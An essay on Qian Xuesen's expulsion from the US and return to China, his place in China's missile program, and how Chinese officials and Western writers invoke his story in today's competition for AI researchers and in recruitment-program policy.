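# Qian Xuesen and returnee scientists in China's recruitment of AI talent

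## Qian Xuesen, the returnees of the 1950s and later recruitment programs

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009; spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in older English sources) was a Chinese aerospace engineer who worked on rockets for the US military in the 1940s and led China's missile program from 1956. In between, the United States revoked his security clearance, restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China. He is the best-known *haigui*, a Chinese person who studied or worked abroad and moved back (the word sounds like "sea turtle"). Chinese officials cite him when they ask scientists abroad, now notably AI researchers, to come home. American writers cite him in arguments over visas and research security. Both groups rely on partly true claims about the 1950s: that Qian returned out of patriotism or that the United States expelled him, and that his return gave China its missiles.

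### California, 1935 to 1955

Qian arrived in the United States in 1935 on a Boxer Indemnity scholarship, which Washington funded with part of the reparations China owed after the Boxer uprising of 1900. He took a master's degree at MIT, where he struggled with the long hours in wind tunnels, according to the historian Shellen Wu's *Tensions of the Endless Frontier*. He then moved to Caltech to work under the Hungarian-born aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, and joined a group of students nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" for their rocket experiments. In 1943 he and two colleagues drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a clearance for secret military research, and in 1945 he went to Germany with the temporary rank of colonel to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he was a full professor at Caltech and head of its new jet propulsion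 center.

The Army revoked Qian's security clearance on June 6, 1950. The suspicion went back to social gatherings in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which the FBI took for meetings of a Communist Party unit. According to Day, in *A dragon in winter*, the allegations shook Qian so badly that two weeks later he announced he would leave for China for good. The FBI grew more suspicious when he began packing his unclassified technical library. In September immigration officers held him for two weeks on Terminal Island, near the port of Los Angeles, until Caltech and his colleagues got him out on bail.

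The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) wanted to deport Qian as an alleged Communist, while the FBI wanted to stop him from taking the military secrets he knew to China. Wu finds that the two agencies apparently never told each other their aims. At a hearing on November 15, 1950, the INS produced no conclusive evidence. Qian admitted that he might have attended gatherings that might have been party meetings, but his name was not on any membership roster. On April 26, 1951, the INS nevertheless ruled that he was a Communist and could be deported. The government did not deport him, but barred him from classified work and from travel outside Los Angeles while he fought the order. According to Day, officials reasoned that after five years Qian would no longer know anything valuable.

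Qian spent part of the time writing *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a textbook on automatic control. Song Jian, a control engineer who worked under Qian in the 1960s and later ran China's state science commission, reported in *Science and Technology Daily* (2015) that Qian said he wanted a subject far enough from weapons that American agents would leave him alone, and had not set out to found a discipline.

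### The 1955 exchange

Qian's case was unusual mainly for its prominence. About 5,000 Chinese students and scientists were in the United States in 1949. *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang 2010) shows that the State Department at first wanted as many as possible to go home, to spread American influence. Hundreds did, but the policy reversed after China entered the Korean War. In September 1951 officials in Honolulu stopped nine students from reboarding the *President Cleveland*, the liner Qian would take four years later. The INS began sending letters threatening would-be returnees with a $5,000 fine or up to five years in prison. About 4,000 of the 5,000 stayed in America, many by choice but some because they had to.

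By 1955 Qian wanted to leave, and he wrote to Beijing for help. He wrote the letter on cigarette paper, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2009). Song says it reached Premier Zhou Enlai, who told his ambassador, Wang Bingnan, to use it at the Geneva talks with the United States as grounds for demanding the return of Qian and other scholars. China released 11 captured American airmen on July 31, and the talks opened on August 1. Caltech says Qian's travel ban was lifted on August 4 in exchange for the airmen, while Song calls their release a gesture of goodwill.

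Evidence from the American side suggests a trade. Wu cites a memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed to President Eisenhower that they exchange the roughly one hundred Chinese students whose cases were still unresolved for American prisoners. Wu also notes that Ambassador Wang asked for Qian by name. A group of the students had petitioned Eisenhower on humanitarian grounds in August 1954, but Wang judges that such appeals mattered less than the US government's wish to get its own people back.

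Qian sailed on September 17. RADII's *It's Not Rocket Science, Except When it is* quotes him as telling a reporter, "I do not plan to come back." He reached Hong Kong on October 8, crossed into the mainland, and was in Beijing by the end of the month.

Historians mostly agree on whether Qian wanted to leave or was driven out by the United States, and the answer depends on the year. Wu writes that Qian had decided to stay and apply for citizenship before the INS brought its case, though his widow later denied that he ever applied. According to Wang, he made plans to return after he lost his clearance. Day adds that he dropped those plans once his colleagues rallied around him, and chose to stay and clear his name. Until June 1950, then, he meant to stay. He then wavered, fought deportation for several years, and by 1955 was asking a foreign government to get him out.

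Qian's own account may be the best evidence against the patriotic version. Song begins his article by saying that Qian answered the motherland's call. But he later reports that in 1986 Qian refused the party leader Hu Yaobang's suggestion that he visit America. Qian said that the US government had persecuted him for more than five years, that he had come home only because it expelled him, and that he would not go back until it made amends. In February 1998 John Gibbons, President Clinton's science adviser, sent Qian a letter apologizing for what he and his family had suffered. Song carried the letter and prints its text in Chinese. Gibbons later told Song that the State Department and the FBI had cleared the wording and that he could do no more.

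Other parts of the US government were still accusing Qian at the time. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing said he had worked on the Titan missile in the 1950s and taken its technology to China. Aftergood (2008) points out that this cannot be true, because the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left. A 1999 congressional report maintained that he had been a spy. His supporters replied that the report lacked evidence, according to Macmillan's US history textbook *The American Promise*. The Titan error is a reason to seek better evidence before accepting either document's claims.

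### Two remarks by Dan Kimball

Accounts of Qian nearly always quote Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy in 1950 and secretary soon after. Kimball knew Qian, found him a lawyer and wanted him to stay in the United States. Two remarks are attributed to Kimball, and one is much better sourced than the other.

In the weaker one, as Song tells it in Science and Technology Daily, Kimball telephones the Justice Department to say that Qian is worth three to five divisions anywhere, and that he would sooner shoot him than let him go to Communist China. Song's footnotes for this cite only four Chinese biographies, published between 2001 and 2014. The historian Ning Wang, who studied the Chinese biographies of Qian in 2011, found that they cite no source material. The South China Morning Post's *Missile pioneer left his mark on both sides of the Pacific* gives a slightly different figure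 ("Wherever he goes, he equals five divisions") and qualifies it with "reportedly". Neither account names anyone who heard him say it. Kimball may well have said something of the sort, since it fits what he wanted in 1950, but that is not enough to treat the number as a US military estimate of Qian's value.

The blunder remark is better supported. Caltech and Macmillan both quote Kimball, in nearly the same words, calling the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did" and adding that Qian was no more a Communist than he was. Neither gives an occasion or a date, but Macmillan's textbook says he made the remark "later", as the wording implies, because Kimball speaks of having forced Qian to go. Kimball was speaking in hindsight and had been on Qian's side from the beginning, but people quote the remark as if the Navy had reached a verdict.

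### Two bombs, one satellite

China's nuclear weapon, missile and satellite programs of the 1950s to 1970s go by the collective name "two bombs, one satellite". The Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles, and Yu and Zheng (2015), in *冷战时代的中国如何造出"两弹一星"* (a Chinese article on how the programs succeeded), explain that the two *dan* were originally the atomic bomb and the missile; the hydrogen bomb joined the first of them later. The main tests were these:

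| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 5, 1960 | First flight of Dongfeng-1, a copy of a Soviet missile |
| March 21, 1962 | Dongfeng-2, the first Chinese design, fails on its first flight |
| June 29, 1964 | Dongfeng-2 succeeds |
| October 16, 1964 | First atomic bomb |
| October 27, 1966 | A Dongfeng-2A carries a live nuclear warhead to its target |
| June 17, 1967 | First hydrogen bomb |
| April 24, 1970 | First satellite, Dongfanghong-1, weighing 173 kg |

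In 1999 the state gave medals to 23 scientists for this work. Nineteen of them had earned degrees or done graduate research abroad: ten in the United States, five in Britain, two in Germany, one in France and one in the Soviet Union. The four who had not were Chen Fangyun, Qian Ji, Yu Min and Zhou Guangzhao. Some accounts give 21, which is the total if one also counts Chen's years in British industry and Zhou's at a Soviet-bloc research institute.

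Wang, who writes about the Chinese who trained in America, counts nine medalists who returned between 1949 and 1957. Others among the 19 had returned before the People's Republic existed, so they were not answering a call from the new government. Qian Sanqiang, no close relation of Qian Xuesen, trained in Paris and was home by 1948. According to Tsinghua University Press' *钱三强* (the title is his name), he led the building of China's first reactor and cyclotron and started the early theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb. Physicists like him did most of the work on the bombs, while Qian Xuesen received his medal for rockets, missiles and the satellite.

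Within months of arriving in China, Qian was head of a new Institute of Mechanics, had sent the leadership a proposal for a defense aviation industry, and was drafting the rocketry section of the national science plan for 1956 to 1967. On October 8, 1956, exactly a year after he reached Hong Kong, the Defense Ministry opened its missile institute, the Fifth Academy, with Qian as director.

China's first missile, though, was a copy of the Soviet P-2, an improved version of the German V-2 with a range of about 500 km. In September 1957 Qian went to Moscow with Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons effort, for the negotiations that produced an agreement on defense technology. The Soviets also promised a prototype atomic bomb, which they never delivered, and in the summer of 1960 they withdrew all their experts. The copied missile flew less than three months after the last of them left. That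 flight probably would not have happened without the Soviet design. The Soviets did not supply Dongfeng-2, whose designers needed two years and three months to get from the failed flight to a successful one.

The state also assigned large numbers of people to the missile and nuclear programs. Song, in Science and Technology Daily, describes the army bringing a whole corps back from Korea to build the Jiuquan missile range, while another built the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. By 1960 the Fifth Academy had taken in more than ten thousand scientists, engineers and graduates, and several thousand officials. During the famine years its staff went hungry like everyone else until Nie begged the regional military commands for food. Most of the people working on the programs had never left China. The physicist Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, earned his degree at Peking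 University.

Qian trained some of the newcomers himself. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reports that there was a severe shortage of qualified people at the start, and that Qian lectured on rocketry and spaceflight at the new University of Science and Technology of China. Claude Brenner, who had studied under him in the United States, remembered his classes there as somewhat frightening because Qian did not allow questions.

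Jiang (2025), in *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons*, credits Qian with the development plan, the organization of research and design, the methods for managing a project with thousands of parts and people, and the technical direction of the 1966 warhead test. The article comes from a special issue of a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal on the "spirit" of the programs, so it may be too generous, but the list is plausible, and most of it is organizational work. In 1960 an air force general took over as director and Qian became his deputy, to free him for technical leadership. Wang makes the stronger claim that the government decided to launch a missile program in large part because Qian had come back. If so, his largest effect came before he had built anything. Song quotes Qian as saying that one or two people could never have done it.

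### The returnees in Mao's campaigns

Qian's welcome was not typical of how returnees fared in the longer run. *百岁留美归国教授* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2025), an interview recorded in 2014 with Wu Dachang, then in his mid-nineties, reports that around 2,000 scholars came back from the West in the 1950s and that many of them never got to do the work they had come back for. Wu studied agricultural engineering in Illinois and Kansas and went home in 1950 hoping to modernize Chinese farming. He ended up teaching in Beijing, and concluded late in life that facts ought to come before political standpoint.

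The returnees did well at first. Wang counts 129 from the United States who joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences between 1949 and 1956, and 109 of them reached senior rank, filling a quarter of all such posts. From the late 1950s, the party targeted returnees in its campaigns. Wu describes the case of Zhu Kezhen, a meteorologist with a Harvard doctorate who was a vice president of the academy. The party labeled his eldest son a rightist in 1958, and the son died in a labor camp in 1961. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, many people who had trained in America were accused of being American agents. Washington had earlier suspected some of them of working for the Chinese Communists.

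Weapons work gave some protection, but not enough to save two of the later medalists. In 1968, members of a rival faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a materials scientist with a Birmingham degree who worked on missiles. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had trained in Berlin and was Qian's deputy in the first satellite group, killed himself the same year. Three decades later, the state counted both men among its 23 heroes. At the nuclear weapons center in Qinghai, more than 4,000 staff had been persecuted by 1971; over 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five.

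Qian survived the Cultural Revolution. Zhou Enlai had put him on a list of people to protect, and when rebels pushed him out of the missile ministry in January 1967, Zhou reversed the ouster. Qian had also made himself politically safe. In 1958 he published an article claiming that farm yields could rise twentyfold, and Wu notes that some critics count it among the inspirations for Mao's disastrous Great Leap Forward. Qian joined the party soon after the article appeared. His survival is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary returnee could expect.

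### From the Thousand Talents Plan to the K visa

After Mao's death, the surviving returnees helped send a new generation to American universities, and most of them stayed there. Wang puts the share at about 90 percent. A US study found that 92 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and technology doctorates in 2002 were still in the United States in 2007. Beijing wanted a reverse brain drain, with trained researchers returning to China, but a scattered network of some 600 recruitment stations around the world had not produced one among top researchers.

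The Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. The plan was mainly for Chinese citizens with established careers abroad as scientists or entrepreneurs, but it also recruited a small number of eminent foreigners. It had a full-time track for people who would move to a Chinese institution and a short-term track for people who kept their jobs overseas. Recruits could get a one-time payment of 1 million yuan (roughly $150,000), research money, help with housing and, for foreigners, a long-stay visa. Some contracts forbade recruits from telling their home universities about the award, a clause that later became important in US prosecutions.

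In 2010 the plan added a branch for scientists under 40 in technical fields. It paid each recruit 500,000 yuan personally and between 1 and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory, and host universities or local governments usually matched the money. Unlike Qian, who was 43 and famous when he sailed, these recruits had most of their careers ahead of them. Within a decade the whole plan had drawn more than 7,000 people. Chinese universities competed for them so hard that the Education Ministry told universities in 2013 and again in 2017 to stop poaching one another's top researchers.

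Publicity for the plan ended in 2018. That June, the US National Intelligence Council said an underlying motive of the plan was to transfer American technology and know-how to China by legal and illegal means. Chinese universities and agencies soon dropped the plan's name from their public notices and took down lists of recipients. In 2019 the government rebranded it as a recruitment scheme for "high-end foreign experts", and recruitment continued. Reuters reported in August 2023 that the main successor was Qiming, a program under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that recruits in fields including semiconductors and does not publish the names of those it selects. Reuters put typical signing bonuses at 3 to 5 million yuan, several times what the old plan had paid. Qiming's secrecy makes it much harder to study than the old plan, whose early recipients outsiders could look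 up by name.

The K visa, which China introduced on October 1, 2025, is quite public by comparison. It is for young foreigners who have a science or technology degree from a recognized university or research institute, or who teach or do research at one. The main novelty is that applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer or host. When the visa was introduced, officials had not made clear whether holders could take an ordinary job. The K visa would not have helped Qian, because Chinese citizens need no visa to go home. It can help recruit ethnic Chinese researchers who have taken another nationality, since China does not recognize dual citizenship, and foreign graduates with no family tie to China.

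## How Chinese officials and state media use Qian's example

Besides offering money and visas, Chinese officials argue that scientists abroad should come home because it is the right thing to do, and they use Qian as an example. They say scientists owe something to their homeland, even if science is international. They also say China needs people who can make the technology it most needs, because other governments can refuse to sell it. Finally, they argue that scientists who trained abroad can do their greatest work in China, where they may get to found a whole field. In the official version of his life, Qian did this by giving up comfort and prestige in California to build rockets for a country that had none.

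In the main speeches and articles of 2026, officials rarely put this argument directly to Chinese AI researchers in the United States. They often praise Qian and often call for AI talent, but seldom do both in the same text.

### Xi Jinping on scientists and talent

Chinese leader Xi Jinping named Qian in a speech to a forum of scientists on September 11, 2020. "Science has no borders, but scientists have motherlands," he said, in the English translation by DigiChina (2020), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. (The translation misspells Qian's name as "Quan Xuesen".) Xi listed him with three other scientists of the older generation who had studied abroad and returned: the geologist Li Siguang and the nuclear physicists Qian Sanqiang and Deng Jiaxian. But he also named younger models, including the mathematician Chen Jingrun, who made his career in China, so he was praising patriotism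 in general and not only the decision to return.

Patriotism also comes first in the "spirit of scientists", a list of six virtues that the Communist Party leadership issued in May 2019. The others are innovation, truth-seeking, dedication without regard for fame or money, teamwork, and helping younger researchers. The list is for everyone in Chinese science, including the many who have never worked abroad. Xi asked them to put the national interest first and to start from the country's needs when choosing research topics.

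Xi said that "two bombs, one satellite" had depended on a group of leading scientists and on the state's power to organize, rather than on a few brilliant returnees. This account is close to the historical record. It is also an argument for state organization rather than recruitment, and Xi went on to call for new national laboratories and for concentrating effort on major tasks.

The 2020 speech does not mention AI, though Xi was already interested in it. In a 2018 speech on science, he put it first among the new information technologies. He also complained that other countries still controlled key technologies China depended on, and listed weak spots from high-end chips to basic algorithms.

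On September 27, 2021, Xi told a party conference on talent that a country as large as China must rely mainly on people it trains itself, and that it was fully able to produce great masters, according to the Chinese text of the speech. He added that this did not mean shutting itself off, and that China should do everything possible to bring in top people it could use. The official English excerpt, *New Vision, Strategy and Measures for Talent Development in the New Era* (2023), includes the principle of recruiting from abroad but ends before the passage on relying mainly on people trained in China, so it reads as somewhat more outward-looking than the full speech.

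Xi did not name Qian or any other modern Chinese scientist in the 2021 text. He cited countries that had been centers of world science, from Italy in the 16th century to the United States in the 20th. The first two scientists he named for the United States were Enrico Fermi and John von Neumann, immigrants from Italy and Hungary. To become such a center, China will need to attract foreign scientists as well as its own emigrants.

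The most recent of these speeches is also the most explicit about AI. On July 8, 2026, Xi spoke at the state science prize ceremony, which was also a joint meeting of China's two national academies and its main association of scientists. He told the scientists to concentrate major projects on frontier fields, and listed AI ahead of quantum technology and the life sciences. He also wanted AI to speed up research in other subjects, and spent part of his sixth and last point on its ethical and safety risks.

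Xi raised recruitment in his third point, which was about young scientists. He said that China should seize a "window" in the global movement of talent and actively bring in outstanding young people and teams from overseas. This was one sentence in a long speech, between a promise of steadier support for early-career researchers and a call to spot scientific promise in teenagers. He did not say what had opened the window, and he did not limit the appeal to AI or to people of Chinese origin. He never mentioned Qian or two bombs, one satellite, but he told his audience to promote the spirit of scientists, once in a passage about research misconduct and again when he asked the academicians to set an example.

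### Qian in the state media of 2026

Journalists had reason to write about Qian in 2026 because it was 115 years since his birth and 70 since he became head of China's missile academy. The volume of coverage is therefore poor evidence of a recruitment drive. It's more useful to look at whom the writers address and what they ask for.

Three days after Xi's July speech, the party magazine People's Forum responded with a commentary by Deng Siyi (2026) on the spirit of scientists. Deng named three heroes whom Xi had left out. He began with Qian and a vow that Chinese writers often quote: "My career is in China, my achievements are in China." The others were Huang Danian, a geophysicist who gave up a comfortable position overseas, and Tu Youyou, who extracted the malaria drug artemisinin after decades of work in China. Deng asked scientists and engineers in general to keep solving hard technical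 problems. He did not mention AI, even in a list of recent advances that ran from quantum information to gene editing.

On October 8, the anniversary of the missile academy's founding, Xinhua (2026) published an interview with Qian's son, Qian Yonggang, who directs the Qian Xuesen Library at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He said he hoped young people would learn from his father's good qualities and help make the country strong. He also said his father had objected to being called the "father of missiles" because the technical leaders alone numbered in the hundreds. Qian Yonggang did not mention AI or scientists who were still abroad.

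Qian seems to have disliked being a model. Gu Jihuan (2026), his secretary for more than 20 years, says that in October 1991, when the state had just given Qian a major award and the newspapers were full of praise, Qian asked another secretary, Tu Yuanji, whether anyone disagreed. Tu admitted hearing people ask why the party had applied its whole policy on intellectuals to one man. Qian worried that too much publicity would discourage other scientists, so he had Tu phone the papers and get the remaining articles pulled.

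Gu's own article is nevertheless a tribute. It focuses on the things Qian refused to do and presents him as an inspiration to scientists working for technological self-reliance. Gu writes that Qian prepared to go home as soon as the People's Republic was founded, but he did so some months later. On October 31, the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (2026) republished an essay with a similarly broad lesson, that people who have learned something should repay their country. Neither piece mentions AI.

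The event that most closely linked Qian, returnees and AI was the July 22 opening of an exhibition about the "strategic scientist" at Shanghai's center for people who have studied abroad (China News Service, 2026). The Shanghai branch of the returnees' association also took members to see Qian's old home and the library. One speaker, Zhang Kechun, an engineering professor at Westlake University in Hangzhou, said he had looked up to Qian since childhood, had chosen to work where stem cell research meets AI, and had come back full-time in 2019. He now leads a team that combines AI with synthetic biology. Shen Lixin, a city official and the association's party secretary, repeated the line about science having no borders and called it the unchanging mission of those who return.

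Shen's audience had already returned. The organizers asked them to carry on the tradition of serving the country, and the report contains no appeal to anyone still in California. AI came up because it is part of Zhang's field. Qian Yonggang told the visitors that the US government had treated his father with great courtesy and tried everything to keep him, but he gave the center a copy of his father's letter asking China to help him leave the United States.

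AI recruiters can make their appeal without citing Qian. On June 26, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) ran a full page on the national returnees' association, whose membership had grown by 77 percent in five years to 390,000. Since 2022 the association has set up 11 "returnee towns", each built around a local industry. In 2025 it started an internship scheme that had recruited more than 600 Chinese students at foreign universities. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told the paper that China needed original work on AI models, algorithms and chips. Wen Jirong, who heads an AI school at Renmin University, discussed the worldwide competition for AI researchers and said the best young scientists mostly want a place where they can work in peace and explore freely. Patriotic themes appear throughout the page, but its practical offers are jobs, internships and good working conditions.

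The last of these items is about Qian's own views on AI. In June a People's Daily social media post, *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (2026) ("What? There was an AI major in 1978?"), profiled Pan Yunhe, one of five students Zhejiang University admitted in 1978 to study AI. In 1991 Qian, then nearly 80, sent Pan a three-page letter. He complained that computers could only calculate and were thoroughly stupid, and congratulated Pan on finding a way forward by adding thinking in images to logical reasoning.

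Qian told a seminar in 1990 that AI researchers were still handling very simple problems that hardly deserved to be called intelligence. He thought the solution was to combine people and machines. Researchers at the Qian Xuesen Library sum up his position as human-machine cooperation with the human in charge. The post also credits him with foreseeing electric cars and virtual reality, and presents all this as proof of his vision. It is aimed at ordinary readers and contains no request or appeal. Pan, its AI pioneer, began his research career at a Chinese university.

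The table compares the main texts from 2026.

| Text | Audience | Names Qian | Discusses AI | Tries to attract people from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Daily post, June | General readers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People's Daily overseas edition, June | Returnees and students abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xi's speech, July | Scientists and officials | No | Yes | Yes |
| People's Forum, July | Scientists in China | Yes | No | No |
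| Shanghai exhibition and visit, July | People who have returned | Yes | Briefly | No |
| Xinhua interview, October | Young people | Yes | No | No |

No row has a yes in all of the last three columns. State media publish so much that an explicit appeal to AI researchers abroad in Qian's name may well exist, but such appeals are clearly not standard. Officials may even be avoiding them. They stopped publicizing the Thousand Talents Plan after American investigators took an interest in it, and a missile designer is an awkward example to use when recruiting people whom the FBI might question. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that different people write the anniversary tributes and the talent policy.

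### Zhu Songchun's proposal

The strongest direct link between AI and Qian's generation comes from Zhu Songchun, a returnee who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu. Zhu, a computer vision researcher with a Harvard doctorate, spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) before moving to Beijing in September 2020 and founding the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's brochure (2026) says he came back as a "strategic scientist" in AI, the same title the Shanghai organizers gave Qian. In his 2021 speech, Xi had used the term for scientists with broad vision who can lead very large teams, and said they must ultimately emerge from the front line of China's own research.

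Zhu is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body whose members submit policy proposals. He submitted his at the session that opened on March 4, 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to a news report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he suggested that China raise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, to the level of a present-day "two bombs, one satellite." The report paraphrases that suggestion, but it quotes Zhu directly as saying that AGI's influence would be equivalent to an "atomic bomb" in information technology.

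Zhu was worried about money and organization. He cited Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and more than $2 billion of American investment in university laboratories, and warned that the gap between the two countries might keep widening. He wanted Beijing to plan research centers, companies and investment funds for AGI, all under Chinese control. In this report he doesn't mention Qian or ask for researchers to come home. His own career fits Qian's story better than almost anyone else's in AI, but he took the state program of the 1960s as his model.

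One weakness of the comparison is that China's missile and bomb designers were pursuing technology that other countries already had, while nobody had built AGI in 2023. Zhu himself does not think China should copy the American approach to AGI. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a January 2025 interview in which he argued against concentrating on large language models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. He preferred to try several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. A crash program suits a known target better than an open search, although the state could fund several searches.

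At the 2024 session Zhu put more emphasis on talent. He said that AGI had become the commanding height of global technological competition and that talent was the key to winning, according to the news site Huanqiu (2024). The measures he cited were all programs for training students in China. Since his return he had set up special AGI classes at Peking University and Tsinghua, and in 2023 eight more institutions had joined a shared doctoral program. China Daily's *What CPPCC members say* (2024) gives the same message in English, that it was crucial to "cultivate" talent.

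### The Qian Xuesen question

Chinese writers also invoke Qian when they discuss training people at home. Late in life he asked why Chinese universities kept failing to produce outstanding people with original achievements, which these writers call the Qian Xuesen question. His son told Xinhua that the verb Qian used, *mao*, suggests crops coming up out of the ground. Education can fertilize the soil, he explained, and with enough nourishment the plants will grow by themselves.

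The question embarrasses the party because it came from the scientist officials praise most and concerns the universities they run. It also suggests that China should improve its own training of scientists. If the problem lies in how China educates people, bringing home scientists trained at Caltech or UCLA only makes up for the failure. Science and Technology Daily made a similar argument in October 2019, on the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, writing that recruitment from abroad could meet temporary or urgent needs but that training innovative scientists at home was the real solution.

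On the same page the physicist Xue Qikun, then a vice president of Tsinghua, said that the Qian Xuesen question was gradually being answered. He thought students and some young professors at Tsinghua and Peking University were already among the best in the world. He was not entirely neutral, since he was partly judging his own university. He had also studied and worked in Japan and the United States, and he said that most researchers at Tsinghua now had some international experience. His evidence for home training therefore depends partly on people who had learned abroad, which makes the two policies harder to separate than the slogans suggest. Xi's 2021 claim that China could produce great masters also reads like a reply to Qian, though Xi did not mention the question.

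Gu illustrates what Qian may have had in mind with a story from June 1964, days before the second attempt to fly the Dongfeng-2 missile. Hot weather was making the fuel evaporate, and the missile looked likely to fall short. Most of the engineers wanted to add propellant, but the tanks had almost no room. A young lieutenant, Wang Yongzhi, proposed draining 600 kg of alcohol to make the missile lighter. When nobody would listen, he went to Qian. Qian had him go through the calculation, then told the chief designer to do it Wang's way, and the flight succeeded. Wang later became the first chief designer of China's crewed space program. On this reading, Chinese institutions need senior people who will listen to junior colleagues, and they could have those without recruiting anyone.

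Universities have also taken up Qian's question. Harbin Engineering University and Northwest University in Xi'an both opened colleges named after him in 2026, and Harbin Engineering made Qian Yonggang honorary dean of its college. In July, Science and Technology Daily presented the colleges as a way to train China's most promising young innovators. The colleges are too new to have results.

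## How Western writers read the story and the programs

American and British writers mostly tell Qian's story as a warning to Washington. In their version, the United States had one of the world's best rocket scientists and hounded him on thin evidence until he went to work for a rival. Officials who investigate China's recruitment programs worry more about scientists who keep working in both countries. Three analysts at Georgetown University argue that a famous scientist's return matters less than people usually assume.

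### The self-inflicted loss

Dunning (2024) gives a detailed version of the warning. He starts with a diagram Qian drew on a Caltech blackboard in 1949, which shows a projectile rising in an arc and then gliding along the curve of the earth, and connects it to the hypersonic weapon China reportedly tested in 2021. He also quotes *The China Cloud*, an American book of the 1960s. *The China Cloud* argues that without American help China would not have built nuclear weapons and the rockets to carry them until the late 1970s, and that Qian might have become a leader of the American space program if the US government had treated him well.

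Qian might well have stayed in the United States. The late-1970s date is much harder to defend, since other physicists did most of the work on the bomb and China's first missile was a Soviet design. China's missile program would probably have been slower without Qian, but nobody knows by how much.

Writers have tied Qian's story to events in the news. In 2018 RADII told it in response to a new one-year limit on visas for Chinese graduate students in some high-tech fields. Just Security's *Anti-Asian Prejudice Undermines U.S. National Security* told it in 2022, after China fired missiles over and around Taiwan. Kathleen Kingsbury, the opinion editor of the New York Times, published her version on May 30, 2025, two days after the State Department said it would revoke the visas of many Chinese students. She calls Qian "one of the keys to winning the Cold War" in the opening, which the UCLA Faculty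 Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025) reprinted.

The United States won the Cold War without Qian. The blogger Greenspun (2025) objected that Frank Whittle and other Europeans had done most of the work on the jet engine two decades before 1950. The objection is slightly unfair, because "jet propulsion" at Caltech also meant rockets, but he is right that Kingsbury inflates Qian's role.

In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) applies Qian's story to AI. He thinks a few exceptional people drive military technology, and that managing AI talent will matter more than tracking chips or computing clusters. He sees Qian's case as an example of how an overly exclusionary immigration policy can backfire. He wants the United States to give green cards to all foreign students who earn science and engineering doctorates at its universities.

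But Rehman also favors banning Americans from working for Chinese AI companies, and wants a "draconian" naturalization and clearance process for AI scientists born in China or Russia. He says the law should limit the screening and officials must not use it as an excuse for racial profiling. The proposal fits awkwardly with his example, because Qian had already passed a security check, and officials still ruled against him without conclusive evidence. Unless officials used better evidence than that, a tougher process would not catch more spies and would mostly produce more cases like Qian's.

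Qian is also an unusual case on which to base a general policy. He had lived in America for 15 years and wanted to stay, and almost nobody in China could do his job. A student who fails to get a visa in 2026 is in a very different position, and China already has plenty of AI researchers. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces researchers on leading models who never trained or worked abroad. Some of those who leave America may also be going for a better job, and a friendlier immigration service would not change their minds. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary republished by CNA, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

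Qian's case also has a selection problem. He is famous because the decision turned out badly, and few people write about the scientists who came under suspicion and stayed. Wu partly avoids this by comparing Qian with two other American-trained scientists: the meteorologist Zhu Kezhen, who made his career in China, and the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu, who stayed in the United States. She also concludes that targeting people by country of origin has not stopped espionage.

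The case for openness is stronger when it doesn't depend on one genius. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, describes a contest between two systems. America's edge has been its ability to attract foreign researchers, keep them and use them well. On this view, nobody has to guess which student will be the next Qian, because small losses add up across thousands of people.

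So far the losses in AI look limited. The United States still keeps most of the top Chinese AI researchers who are already there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but a growing number of talented researchers may be choosing never to come. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad, but that China has still found it difficult to benefit. If American policy is doing harm, it may be mainly by deterring people from coming, which Qian's story does little to explain.

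### Recruitment as technology transfer

Openness also has critics, including the House Select Committee on China, whose 2026 press release *House Passes Select Committee National Security Wins in Funding Legislation* accuses China of having exploited that openness for decades. The staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the best-known official case against the recruitment programs in *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (November 2019), which focused on the Thousand Talents Plan and drew on contracts that recruits had signed.

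The investigators' most common concern was undisclosed second posts. Some recruits kept their American jobs and federal grants without reporting that a Chinese institution was also paying them. American agencies ask about outside jobs and funding to find out whether a researcher has enough time for a project, has a conflict of interest, or is taking money twice for the same work. They can't check any of this if the researcher leaves the Chinese post off the form.

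The contracts were another problem. Some gave the Chinese institution rights to the recruit's inventions, required secrecy, or called for the recruit to bring in other scientists. The investigators also described "shadow labs" in China that duplicated recruits' research in the United States. A Chinese university could use such a lab to get the methods and results of taxpayer-funded American research, possibly before publication.

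The staff also reported that one researcher at an Energy Department laboratory took more than 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China. They criticized the FBI for taking nearly two years to give the grant agencies the information needed to identify recruits.

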